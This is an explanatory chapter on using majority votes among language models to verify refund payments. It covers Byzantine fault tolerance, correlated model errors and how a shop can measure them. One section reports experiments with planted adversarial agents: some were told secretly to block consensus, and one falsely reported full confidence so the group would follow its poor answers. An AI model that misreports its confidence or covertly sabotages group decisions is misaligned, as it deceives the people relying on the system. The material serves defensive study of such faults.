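Voting helps only if p is below 0.5. On an email that each model misreads 60% of the time, a vote of three fails 65% of the time and a vote of five fails 68% of the time. The vote counter can fail too. If it miscounted 1% of the time, the overall failure rate would be about 1.7%, and the counter would cause most of those failures. Code that compares three numbers should miscount far less often, but an LLM that reads three answers and picks a winner might not.

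### Majority, median and weighted votes

The right kind of vote depends on the output.

| Output | Suitable vote | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Median | 59.9, 60.1 and 66.0 give 60.1 |
| Refund amount or order number | Majority of exact matches | $40, $40 and $80 give $40 |
| Yes or no, from models with known error rates | Weighted | The more accurate model counts for more |
| Apology | None | Check each one against the written specification |

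The median is the middle value. If fewer than half of the readings are wrong, it lies between the lowest and highest correct readings. It is therefore much safer than the average, which in the tank example would be 62.0. However, the median of $40, $46 and $80 is $46, which is wrong, and the median of three order numbers may belong to another customer. For these outputs, the gate should require a majority and hold the payment if there is no majority.

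A weighted vote makes sense when some voters are known to be better than others. For independent answers to a yes-or-no question, with yes and no equally likely beforehand, the best weight for each voter is the natural logarithm of (1 − p)/p, where p is its error rate. A model that errs 1% of the time gets a weight of 4.6, and one that errs 10% of the time gets 2.2, so the better model narrowly outvotes two of the weaker ones. But it has only a 55% chance of being right when both disagree with it, so a payment that depends on the answer should wait for an employee to review it.

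### When two answers count as the same

Three thermometers return numbers in the same unit, but three models might write "$40", "40.00 USD" and "forty dollars". A program that compares the text would treat them as three different answers. The shop can avoid this by requiring an amount in cents and a currency code, so all three become 4000 and USD.

Free text needs a looser rule for matching answers. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) convert each answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group answers whose similarity is at least 0.85. In their example, "$5M" and "$5,000,000" are grouped together. But "refund the customer $40" and "refund the customer $46" differ by one character, so their embeddings may well be similar enough to group too. An LLM then picks the best answer from the largest group, so if both refunds were in that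 group, one model would choose between them rather than the vote.

A matching rule that separates answers with the same meaning can split a correct majority, causing the gate to hold a good payment. If the rule combines answers that differ, a wrong payment can go out with apparently unanimous support. Tolerances can also make the grouping ambiguous. If amounts within $5 of each other count as equal, then $40 matches $44 and $44 matches $48, but $40 doesn't match $48. Whether the three form one group depends on how the program builds groups.

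Records with several fields can go wrong even when every match is exact. Suppose order 10428 belongs to another customer, who bought two lamps at $20 each:

| | Order | Quantity | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10482 | 1 | $40 |
| Model B | 10482 | 2 | $80 |
| Model C | 10428 | 2 | $40 |
| Majority for each field | 10482 | 2 | $40 |

Each model's record is consistent, but combining them gives a record that no model produced and that contains an error, because two lamps on order 10482 cost $80. The gate should compare whole records, and here it would find no majority.

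### Sampling one model again or asking a different one

The cheapest way to get five answers is to ask the same model five times. This works if its errors are random. If a thermometer reads six degrees high, however, the average of five readings will also be about six degrees high. In general, if a sensor has a constant bias b and random noise with variance σ², the mean squared error of an average of n readings is

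b² + σ²/n

More readings shrink only the second term.

Suppose a model always misreads the same 4% of emails and gets about 1% of the others wrong at random, for an overall error rate of 5%. A vote among three samples almost eliminates the random errors, but the error rate falls only to about 4%.

A different model may not share the misreading, because it has different weights and perhaps different training data. How often different models fail together has to be measured, but Patel and colleagues report that failures are less correlated between model families than between samples of one model. A vote among different models is therefore usually better than a vote among samples of one model, if the shop can afford it.

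### How many voters are needed

If the gate counts the votes and the shop trusts the gate, the shop needs 2f + 1 voters to tolerate f wrong ones, because the f + 1 correct voters can outvote them. If the gate only has to detect a disagreement and hold the payment, f + 1 voters are enough, because at least one will be right and will differ from any that are wrong.

Without a trusted counter, the voters have to agree among themselves, which is harder. Suppose the shop has no gate, and one agent reads the email, another pays the refund, and a third writes to the customer. The reader sends the payer a refund amount of $40, but the writer reports to the payer that the reader sent it $80. The payer can't tell whether the writer is faulty or the reader sent them different amounts. Because the reader may be sound, the payer must use the $40 it received directly. For the same reason, the writer must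 use the $80 it received directly. So if the reader is the faulty one, the customer gets a message promising $80 and a payment of $40.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) proves that three participants cannot solve this by exchanging unsigned messages if one of them is faulty. In general, tolerating f faulty participants requires at least 3f + 1 participants in total. With a fourth agent, the three that receive the amount from the reader tell each other what they received, and each takes the majority of its three values. If one of the three passes on a false amount, the other two still have two correct copies each. If the reader sends three different amounts, all three agents end up with the same three values and no majority, so they all use the same default. The default in the paper is to retreat, and the shop's should be to hold the payment.

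| Wrong voters to tolerate | Detect only | Trusted counter | Agreement by unsigned messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

Unforgeable signatures remove the 3f + 1 limit, because a signed message proves what the reader sent. A faulty reader can still sign a wrong amount and send the same one to everyone.

#### Correct voters must agree with each other

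The 2f + 1 rule assumes that all correct voters give the same answer. Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, tested a system in which correct voters did not all give the same answer. LLMs scored each proposed answer on five criteria, and the system combined their scores with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the score lists. Jo started with eight honest evaluators and added corrupt ones that gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to the rest. The system chose a correct answer with six corrupt evaluators, but it chose the bad one with seven.

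The honest evaluators still outnumbered the corrupt ones eight to seven, so the 2f + 1 rule alone doesn't explain the failure. Jo uses a slightly stricter limit, which allows at most six of 15 to be corrupt. The seventh probably made the difference because the corrupt evaluators gave identical scores while the honest ones varied widely, and a tight cluster pulls the geometric median strongly towards itself.

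Voters also have to work from the same information. A summary on the University of Wisconsin's site, also titled *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, lists this as a condition for reliable majority voting. If an employee changes the order record while the models are reading it, two sound models may return different refunds. The gate should save one copy of the email and the record and give that copy to every model.

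Voting on an action can go wrong even when no voter is faulty. Lamport's *Reliable distributed multiprocess systems* gives the example of three computers that vote on airline reservations, each of which needs two "yes" votes. Three requests arrive at different computers when only two seats are left. Each computer votes "yes" to two requests, so there are six "yes" votes in all. If each request gets two of them, the airline sells three seats. The shop could overpay in the same way if models voted on several refunds for one order. The models should therefore vote only on the content of each email and leave the refundable balance to the gate.

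### The Six Sigma Agent

Patel and colleagues, who work at the software company Lyzr, make the boldest claim for voting. Their system, published in January 2026, divides a task into small steps and gives each step to five inexpensive models, which vote on the result. If the vote is contested, the system adds voters, up to a total of 13. For models that are wrong 5% of the time, they claim an error rate per step of 0.11% with five voters and 3.4 per million with up to 13, which is the target of Six Sigma, a quality standard from manufacturing.

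An appendix explains that these figures "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", so they are calculations and not counts of errors. The formula extends the one for three voters to any odd number n:

P(vote fails) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for every k greater than n/2

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k wrong voters from n. For 13 voters and p = 0.05, the formula gives about 1.0 error per million steps, which is lower than the claimed 3.4 per million. The researchers would have to observe about 880,000 steps without an error to confirm the claimed rate by counting, at 95% confidence.

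The calculation assumes that the models' errors are independent. Patel and colleagues justify this by using different random seeds and temperatures, but these affect only the random part of a model's error. They also give a formula for correlated errors, in which all the voters share the same result with probability ρ and are independent otherwise:

P(vote fails) = (1 − ρ) × P(independent vote fails) + ρp

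The paper estimates ρ at 0.08 for models from different families. The last term is then 0.08 × 0.05, or 0.4%, which is 4,000 failures per million and more than 1,000 times the claimed rate. Adding voters can't reduce that term because it doesn't contain n. The paper nevertheless concludes that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. That appears to be an algebra mistake, because solving the same formula for 13 voters gives a limit of about 0.00005.

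The rule for adding voters causes another problem. The published algorithm accepts an answer once 60% of the voters agree, and three out of five is 60%. If three models make the same mistake, the algorithm accepts it without asking anyone else. (The case studies describe adding voters after a 3–2 split, which would require a higher threshold.)

Patel and colleagues assume that wrong answers are diverse too, so that they seldom form a majority. But wrong refunds tend to be one of three amounts, $46, $80 or $86, because the models all take their numbers from the same order record. On a yes-or-no question, all wrong answers are the same.

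The paper classes model errors as crash faults because models don't deliberately try to defeat the vote. But a crash fault normally means that a component stops, whereas a model can return a wrong refund that looks just like a correct one. If models could only stop, the gate could trust any answer that arrived, and f + 1 voters would be enough. The paper's figure of 2f + 1 voters is still right because a trusted program counts the votes, not because the errors are crash faults.

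Voting can still help, because five models with fairly independent errors should be more accurate than one of them. But Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct errors that all the models share, and their evidence doesn't support a figure anywhere near 3.4 per million.

### Two studies of malicious agents

Other researchers have tested groups of LLM agents that exchange messages before deciding, and their results seem to conflict. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that groups of seven agents could tolerate six malicious members on arithmetic problems. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) reported in *Can AI Agents Agree?* that a single disruptive agent was enough to make consensus collapse.

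Zheng and colleagues tested a group of agents on ten school arithmetic problems, and the group reached the right answer on seven to nine of them, depending on how the agents were connected. But the six "malicious" agents were an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, with the same instruction as the good agent to be helpful and solve the problem step by step. Before any discussion, between 63% and 71% of the agents' answers were already right. The experiment shows that a group can cope with weaker members, but none of those members had been told to mislead the others.

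The same groups were less dependable on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game. The group gave the right kind of response to between one and nine of the ten questions, depending on how its models were connected.

Berdoz and colleagues set a different task. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50, and the honest agents had to settle on one of their starting numbers within 50 rounds. No number was better than another. Even with no disruptive agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of the two models succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. When the researchers added agents with secret instructions to prevent agreement, the groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid number.

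The eight honest agents had enough votes to end the game without the disruptive one. However, one line in their instructions stated that all agents had to propose the same number to win, which may have encouraged them to keep waiting for the disruptive agent. The study also used only two fairly small models and one disruptive strategy, so the "collapse" may not occur in other groups.

Much of the difference comes from the tasks. An agent that receives a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem can redo the sum, so it can check answers as well as vote on them. In the agreement game, any number is as good as another, so an agent that receives 37 has nothing to check. It can only watch what the others propose, which a disruptive agent can keep changing.

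#### Agents that lie about their confidence

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) later tested this explanation more directly. It used a method, also proposed by Zheng and colleagues, that gives more weight to confident answers. One of the seven agents was an adversary that gave poor answers and always reported a confidence of 1.0. On 30 commonsense questions, with every agent connected to every other, the share of correct answers fell from 69% to 14% after the agents exchanged messages. The experiment tested only self-reported confidence. Another version of the method reads confidence from a model's internal activity, which is harder to fake.

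Lee and colleagues then had each agent score the answers it received, discard some that scored below its own, and revise its answer if another seemed better. On the same questions, accuracy was 69.5% both before and after the exchange. On a set of competition mathematics problems, they combined four agents using GPT-5.6 Sol with three adversaries. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents started with perfect scores. Their accuracy fell to 10% with the confidence method, but only to 93% when they scored the answers themselves.

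That last result was slightly worse than the group would have achieved without discussion. Four of the seven agents were right on every problem before they exchanged any messages, so a trusted program that counted their first answers would have scored 100%. The shop should therefore collect each model's answer separately and let the gate count them, unless it has evidence that discussion helps on its own refunds.

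Lee and colleagues also tested their method only on questions with a definite answer that an agent could try to verify. It would not help decide whether a customer deserves a voucher. Voting is most useful for questions that have a right answer but no exact check, such as how many lamps the email describes as broken.

### Cost and delay

Five votes require five model calls. Patel and colleagues report saving 80% by replacing one expensive model with several inexpensive ones, but they also describe the inexpensive models as five times cheaper. At that price, five calls to inexpensive models would cost the same as one call to the expensive model.

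Calls can run in parallel, but the gate has to wait for the slowest one it needs. Patel and colleagues found that five parallel calls took about 47% longer than one. Discussion between agents takes many more calls and much more time. In Lee and colleagues' method, n agents and T rounds require n(1 + 2T) calls, which is 91 calls per question for seven agents and six rounds. Jo's system took about 221 seconds to reach a decision, regardless of how many agents were corrupt. That delay is acceptable for a customer's refund but often too long for a command to a machine.

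The shop can save most of the cost of a third vote by asking two models first and the third only if they disagree. If the first two agree, the third can't change the result. If each is wrong 5% of the time, independently, they will disagree on at most 9.5% of refunds. The shop then makes about 2.1 calls per refund on average instead of three, and the decisions are the same. The disadvantage is a longer wait when the third model is needed.

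### When disagreement should hold the payment

A 2–1 vote is much weaker evidence than a unanimous one. Suppose three models are each wrong 5% of the time, independently, and always make the same mistake when they are wrong. The chance of two correct answers and one wrong one is 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, and the chance of one correct answer and two wrong ones is 3 × 0.95 × 0.05². Dividing the first by their sum gives 0.95, so a 2–1 majority is right 95% of the time, no more often than a single model, because the dissenting vote cancels one of the other two. Most of the benefit of a three-way vote comes when all three agree.

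As with the alarm threshold, whether 95% is good enough depends on the size of the payment. The table uses the same assumptions for 10,000 refunds. A wrong payment again costs the full refund, and each hold costs $2. The table leaves out the cost of the model calls.

| Rule | Wrong payments | Holds | Cost for $5 refunds | Cost for $40 refunds | Cost for $400 refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 500 | 0 | $2,500 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
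| Two models must agree | 25 | 950 | $2,025 | $2,900 | $11,900 |
| Majority of three | 72.5 | 0 | $363 | $2,900 | $29,000 |
| Three models must agree | 1.25 | 1,425 | $2,856 | $2,900 | $3,350 |

For $5 refunds, accepting the majority vote is cheapest. For $400 refunds, the gate should hold the payment unless all three models agree. At $40, the three voting rules cost the same, because a 5% chance of losing $40 is an expected loss of $2, which equals the cost of a hold. The shop might then require two models to agree, since that needs the fewest calls.

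Some disagreements between models should cause a hold whatever the amount. If the models return different order numbers and the majority is wrong, the payment would go to a stranger. Disagreement about an action that nobody can undo, such as deleting a customer's account, should also cause a hold.

Adding voters until one side wins can also hide a useful warning. In one of Patel and colleagues' cases, 13 models split 9–4 over an exception in a software contract, and the system accepted the majority answer. If each model were independently wrong 5% of the time, four or more would be wrong in about 0.3% of votes. A split like that suggests the clause is ambiguous or unusually hard for these models, and either would be a good reason to ask a lawyer. When the published algorithm runs out of voters, it accepts the largest group's answer, even if that group is not a majority. The response was better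 in another case, where a 3–2 split over the severity of a security problem led to a human review.

The costs in the table are correct only if the models' errors are independent. If the three models always made the same mistakes, every rule would produce 500 wrong payments and no holds.

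## Measuring how often the models fail together

The costs and error rates for voting in the last section mostly assume that the models make mistakes independently. A plane crash near Perpignan, in the south of France, shows what can happen when voters share a fault. On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany Flight 888T, an Airbus A320, was on a test flight before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand. Its computers compared readings from three angle-of-attack sensors.

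Three days earlier, a maintenance company had rinsed the aircraft with water without protecting the sensors. Water entered at least two of the three and froze at cruising altitude, according to FlightGlobal's report on the French investigation. The two frozen sensors gave wrong values that agreed with each other. The computers rejected any value that differed too much from the other two, so they rejected the only correct one.

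The crew did not know that ice had blocked the sensors, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the investigators' final report. At about 3,000 feet, they slowed the aircraft to check its automatic stall protection. The protection relied on the sensors and did not respond correctly. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board. The improvised test at such a low altitude was a cause of the accident, along with the vote.

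Three models can reject a correct refund in the same way. If two of them misplace the decimal point in a $40 refund, the readings are $400, $400 and $40, and the majority is $400. The gate would still stop that payment because it exceeds the $86 order total. If the readings were $80, $80 and $40, the gate would not stop the $80 payment, because it is below the order total.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The sensors failed together because they shared a rinse, and models may do the same because they share training text, an ambiguous refund policy in the prompt, or a false price from the database.

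### Adding shared failures to the voting formula

Reliability engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures strikes all the components at once, and that the rest are independent. If each model gets a refund wrong with probability p, they all fail together with probability βp, and each fails separately with probability q = (1 − β)p. A vote of three goes wrong if the shared failure happens, or if it doesn't and at least two models fail separately:

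P(vote fails) = βp + (1 − βp)(3q² − 2q³)

With p = 0.05 and β = 0.3, the shared part is 0.015 and q is 0.035. The vote then fails about 1.9% of the time, compared with 0.7% if errors were independent. Shared failures account for about four fifths of that 1.9%. Extra voters can't reduce these shared failures, as in Patel and colleagues' formula for correlated errors. The table shows the failure rate of the vote when each model is wrong 5% of the time.

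| Share of failures in common (β) | Three voters | Five voters | 13 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A small β matters even more in a system that relies on many layers of protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, where harm occurs only if all ten fail. The probability of harm is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and one in ten if they are perfectly correlated. If 1% of each technique's failures are shared, the beta-factor formula gives a probability of about one in 1,000.

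The model is crude. It allows for one component failing or all of them failing, but not for two sensors freezing while a third works. It also doesn't explain why language models from different companies would fail on the same email.

### Why separate versions fail on the same inputs

In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published an explanation of why programs fail together. They were studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes a vote. The versions can fail on the same inputs even if the teams never copy or contact each other, because some inputs are harder than others.

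Write θ for the chance that a separately built version fails on a particular input. The average of θ over all inputs is p, the overall error rate. On any one input, two versions fail independently, so both fail with probability θ². Averaging over the inputs gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise two versions fail together more often than p².

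Suppose 90% of the shop's emails are clear, and each model misreads 1% of them. The other 10% are confusing, and each model misreads 41% of those. Each model is then wrong on 5% of all emails. Two models are both wrong on 1.7% of emails, nearly seven times the 0.25% that p² gives. A vote of three fails on 3.7%, not much better than one model.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the theory to versions that find different inputs hard:

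P(A and B both fail) = p_A × p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if A and B tend to fail on the same emails. It can also be negative, for example if A fails more often on long emails and B on short ones. The two then fail together even less often than independent models would. So the shop should look for models that tend to fail on different emails, whether or not different companies made them.

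### Programs by students and by coding agents

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment they published in 1986. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random ones. The versions failed together significantly more often than independence predicted. The same team later found that a few kinds of mistake, mostly in the geometry, caused most of the shared failures.

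Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of the students. They combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages to make 69 versions, and 48 of these passed the 200 tests. On the million random inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times if failures had been independent.

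Using different languages and tools often made no difference. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and 81 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake involved finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger when the points lie nearly in a line. Ron and colleagues attribute much of the overlap to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but this mistake was a geometrical shortcut rather than a misunderstanding of the task.

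They then tried all 17,296 possible votes of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a triple, but one very poor program, which failed 10,469 tests, accounts for 218 of the 387. The median was zero for both single programs and triples. The share with at least one failure fell less sharply than the average, from 44% to 32%.

The published totals fit a simple pattern in which 18 programs failed the same 419 tests and two others shared ten more failures. This pattern gives exactly 429 joint failures, an average of 130.99 failures per triple, and 11,844 triples that never fail, all matching the results. If this is what happened, a triple's success depended almost entirely on whether at least two of its members had made the circle mistake. A vote among all 48 programs would have overruled that mistake, because the other 30 had the geometry right.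 Extra voters can therefore help even when programs share failures, contrary to what the beta-factor model would suggest. But if most of the available models make the mistake, extra voters will only confirm it.

#### Less than half of the expected gain

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) covers far more tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded the programs that failed basic tests and held votes among the rest.

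On average, a single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time. A vote among three programs raised this to 90%, and a vote among five to 91%. Nogueira and colleagues compared each gain with the gain expected if the same programs had failed independently. Votes among three achieved 43% of the expected gain, and votes among five achieved 44%.

| Voters | Three programs | Five programs |
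|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| At least two different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Mixing models helped much more than mixing languages, and changing the prompt made little difference. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone solved 98% of its problems, and the best pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, solved 97%. The 98% excludes programs that failed the basic tests. None of the twelve models is among the strongest of late 2026.

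The researchers also examined roughly 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying fault, a rule of thumb that ignored how the values were arranged on a grid. Two models can therefore share a misunderstanding even when their recorded failures differ.

### How often wrong answers match

When two models misread the same email, the error is most dangerous if both return the same wrong amount, because the gate then has no disagreement to detect.

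*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. In a collection of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after accounting for whether they came from the same company.

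Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, so 60% overstates how much the models themselves resemble each other. If one wrong option is much more tempting than the others, people who have never met will choose it too. The shop could still get the same wrong answer from several models, because $80 is a tempting mistake when an email mentions two lamps.

#### Correcting for accuracy

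Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so researchers subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. One common measure, error consistency, is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of cases in which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of refunds. Independent models would both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so c_exp is 0.82. If c_obs is 0.94, κ is 0.12/0.18, or 0.67. κ is zero when the models' errors overlap no more than chance would predict, and one when they fall on exactly the same cases.

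*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended this measure to Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). CAPA counts two different wrong answers, such as $46 and $80, as a disagreement. It also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, not only their final choices. As measured by CAPA, models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

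Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Kim and colleagues describe a simple way this can happen, in which the judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. A shop that has a second model score the first model's refund records therefore has the same problem as a shop that has two models vote.

#### Fifteen models on Colombian law

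In October 2026, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law, without access to any sources (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*). When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 0.843, lower than the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.905.

The figures from Manrique and colleagues show that majority voting did not beat the best model, which is a narrower claim than their conclusion that voting does not help. The 15 models averaged about 0.75, and the vote scored ten points higher, beating 11 of them. It lost to the best model partly because it gave a model that scored 0.577 the same weight as one that scored 0.905. If the models had been independent, with an accuracy of 0.75 each, the vote would have scored about 0.98. The actual vote therefore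 achieved roughly 0.4 of the gain expected from independent models, close to what Nogueira and colleagues found for programs.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Each question had four options, so at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure is therefore not good evidence that the group "knows" the answer, although the researchers interpret it that way.

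Some of the hardest questions also relied on a document that the models had not received, and one had a mistake in its answer options. The refund models would similarly share an error if the shop left part of the order record out of every prompt.

#### Forecasts and fact-checks

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three act like "a single oracle with noise".

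The 0.77 correlation is hard to interpret because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models share the same outcome, which can make their errors correlate even if their forecasts don't. If half the outcomes are "yes", two forecasters who know nothing and independently give random answers around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, will have errors with a correlation of 0.86. The models may well share biases, since all three overestimated the chance of "yes", but the correlation doesn't establish how much.

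Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues avoided this problem by using error consistency in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (November 2026). Four open-weight models judged the same 300 claims from the same evidence. Each model could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient.

| Pair of models | Error consistency (κ) |
|---|---|
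| Qwen 27B and Gemma 31B | 0.78 |
| Qwen 9B and Qwen 27B | 0.52 |
| Qwen 9B and Gemma 31B | 0.51 |
| Qwen 9B and Nemotron 30B | 0.28 |

The larger Qwen and Gemma models had the most similar errors of any pair, even though they come from different companies. Both were wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Both tended to answer that the evidence was insufficient when the reference verdict was more definite. In this comparison, models of different sizes from the same family had more independent errors than these two did.

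Low overlap is useful only if the voter is also accurate. Nemotron 30B's errors overlapped least with Qwen 9B's, but Nemotron was right on only 99 claims, compared with 186 for Qwen 9B. Adding a voter that is often wrong where the others are right mostly produces more holds.

Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a second stage that could replace the first model's verdict. The improvement ranged from ten points, where the second stage's errors overlapped least with the first model's (κ = 0.34), to three points, where they overlapped most (κ = 0.65). The ten-point gain only brought a weaker model up to the 186 correct verdicts that Qwen 9B reached alone. These comparisons cover six arrangements and two first-stage models, so they suggest a pattern but don't establish it.

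### Evidence that models differ in useful ways

Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *The ORCA Benchmark*. They gave five models 500 everyday calculations in areas such as finance, health and physics. The correlation in correctness between pairs of models ranged from 0.38 to 0.65, which they read as partial diversity. Most of the researchers work for Omni Calculator, whose calculators supplied the reference answers.

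Even a correlation of 0.4 makes joint failures more common. Two models that are each wrong about half the time, as these were, would both be wrong on 25% of questions if their errors were independent, but on 35% with this correlation. About two thirds of the errors were in rounding or arithmetic. The shop avoids these by leaving the multiplication to ordinary code.

Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to predict which models will share errors (*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*). They collected the answers of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them in pairs, much as a zip program shrinks files. Compressing two texts together saves space if they contain similar sequences, so a small saving suggests that the models produce text differently. They adjusted the result for how often each character appears, so that it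 reflected the order of the text.

They then compared the models' errors on ten sets of questions with definite answers. Because some wrong options are especially tempting, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question would match anyway. On a scale where 0 is chance, the remaining overlap averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar text and 0.086 for those with the least. After they adjusted for accuracy and similarity of meaning, more similar text was still associated with more overlap on all ten sets.

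The shop could use this method to shorten its list of candidate models before employees check any refunds. The method would not be enough to choose the voters, because the relationship was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22, and even the least similar pairs shared more wrong answers than would be expected by chance.

### Measuring overlap on the shop's own refunds

None of these studies provides a β for refund emails, so the shop has to measure the overlap itself, with the models and prompts it plans to use.

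To collect labelled cases, employees decide the correct refund for a random sample of past requests, working from the email and the order. They should not see the models' answers, because a plausible wrong amount, such as $80, may persuade them too. Reviewing only the requests on which the models disagree would take less time, but it would miss the failures the shop most needs to count, those in which the models agree on a wrong amount.

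**Count the joint failures.** Each candidate model reads a saved copy of every request. If model i fails on F_i of the T cases and model j on F_j, independence predicts

E_ij = F_i × F_j / T

joint failures. Nogueira and colleagues used this formula, and they divided the difference between the observed and expected counts by its standard deviation:

Z = (O_ij − E_ij) / √V, where V = F_i F_j (T − F_i)(T − F_j) / (T²(T − 1))

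A Z above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. The table gives invented results for three models on 2,000 refunds. In the last two columns, the gate pays a refund only if both models return the same amount. A wrong payment costs $40 and a hold costs $2, as before.

| Pair | Failures | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed | Z | Same wrong amount | Holds | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
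| A and B | 100, 100 | 5 | 40 | 16.5 | 34 | 126 | $1,612 |
| A and C | 100, 120 | 6 | 12 | 2.6 | 9 | 199 | $758 |
| B and C | 100, 120 | 6 | 15 | 3.9 | 11 | 194 | $828 |

Model A works better paired with C than with B, even though C is the least accurate of the three. A and C disagree more often, so pairing them causes more holds, but it lets through only nine wrong payments, compared with 34 for A and B. Any of the three pairs is cheaper than model A alone, which would cost $4,000.

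**Difficulty may explain the overlap.** The formula for E assumes that all cases are equally hard, but the Eckhardt-Lee result shows that this is a poor assumption. Nogueira and colleagues therefore analysed ordinary tests and edge cases separately. If 200 of the 2,000 emails are confusing, and A and B each make 82 of their 100 errors on those, applying the formula separately to the confusing emails and the rest gives a total of about 34 expected joint failures. Difficulty would then explain most of the 40 joint failures. The wrong payments cost the same either way, but the remedy differs. Another model may be just as likely to fail on the confusing emails, so the tick-box form for damaged items might help more.

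The shop can estimate how much voting helps by replaying its voting rule on the recorded answers and counting the errors. Suppose all three models fail on eight of the refunds. At least two are then wrong on 51 refunds, so the vote makes 51 errors, compared with an average of about 107 for a single model. If the models failed independently, the vote would make about 16. The vote has therefore removed 56 of the 90 errors it would remove with independent models, a fraction of 0.62. The shop should also compare the vote with its best single model, since several of the votes above made more errors than the best single model.

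Ten candidate models make 45 pairs, and the lowest error overlap among them is probably partly luck. To get a fairer estimate, the shop can choose the two voting models using half of the labelled cases and measure their overlap on the other half. It has to measure the overlap again when a model or the prompt changes, just as it has to reset the alarm threshold.

### Rare and new inputs

A few thousand labelled refunds are enough to detect a large overlap in the models' errors, but not to rule out a small one. If two models are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about one refund in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that the actual rate is no higher than that, the shop would need about 30,000 labelled refunds with no joint failures.

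The coding-agent experiment had this problem. All 48 programs passed 200 tests, yet many of them shared the circle mistake, which affected about one random input in 2,400. A test set would have needed more than 7,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one of those cases.

Unusual inputs may also produce more overlap than ordinary ones. Nogueira and colleagues found an average Z of 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Part of that increase arises because Z grows with the number of tests, and each problem had about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests. But the result fits the theory, since the hardest inputs are those on which every model has a high θ.

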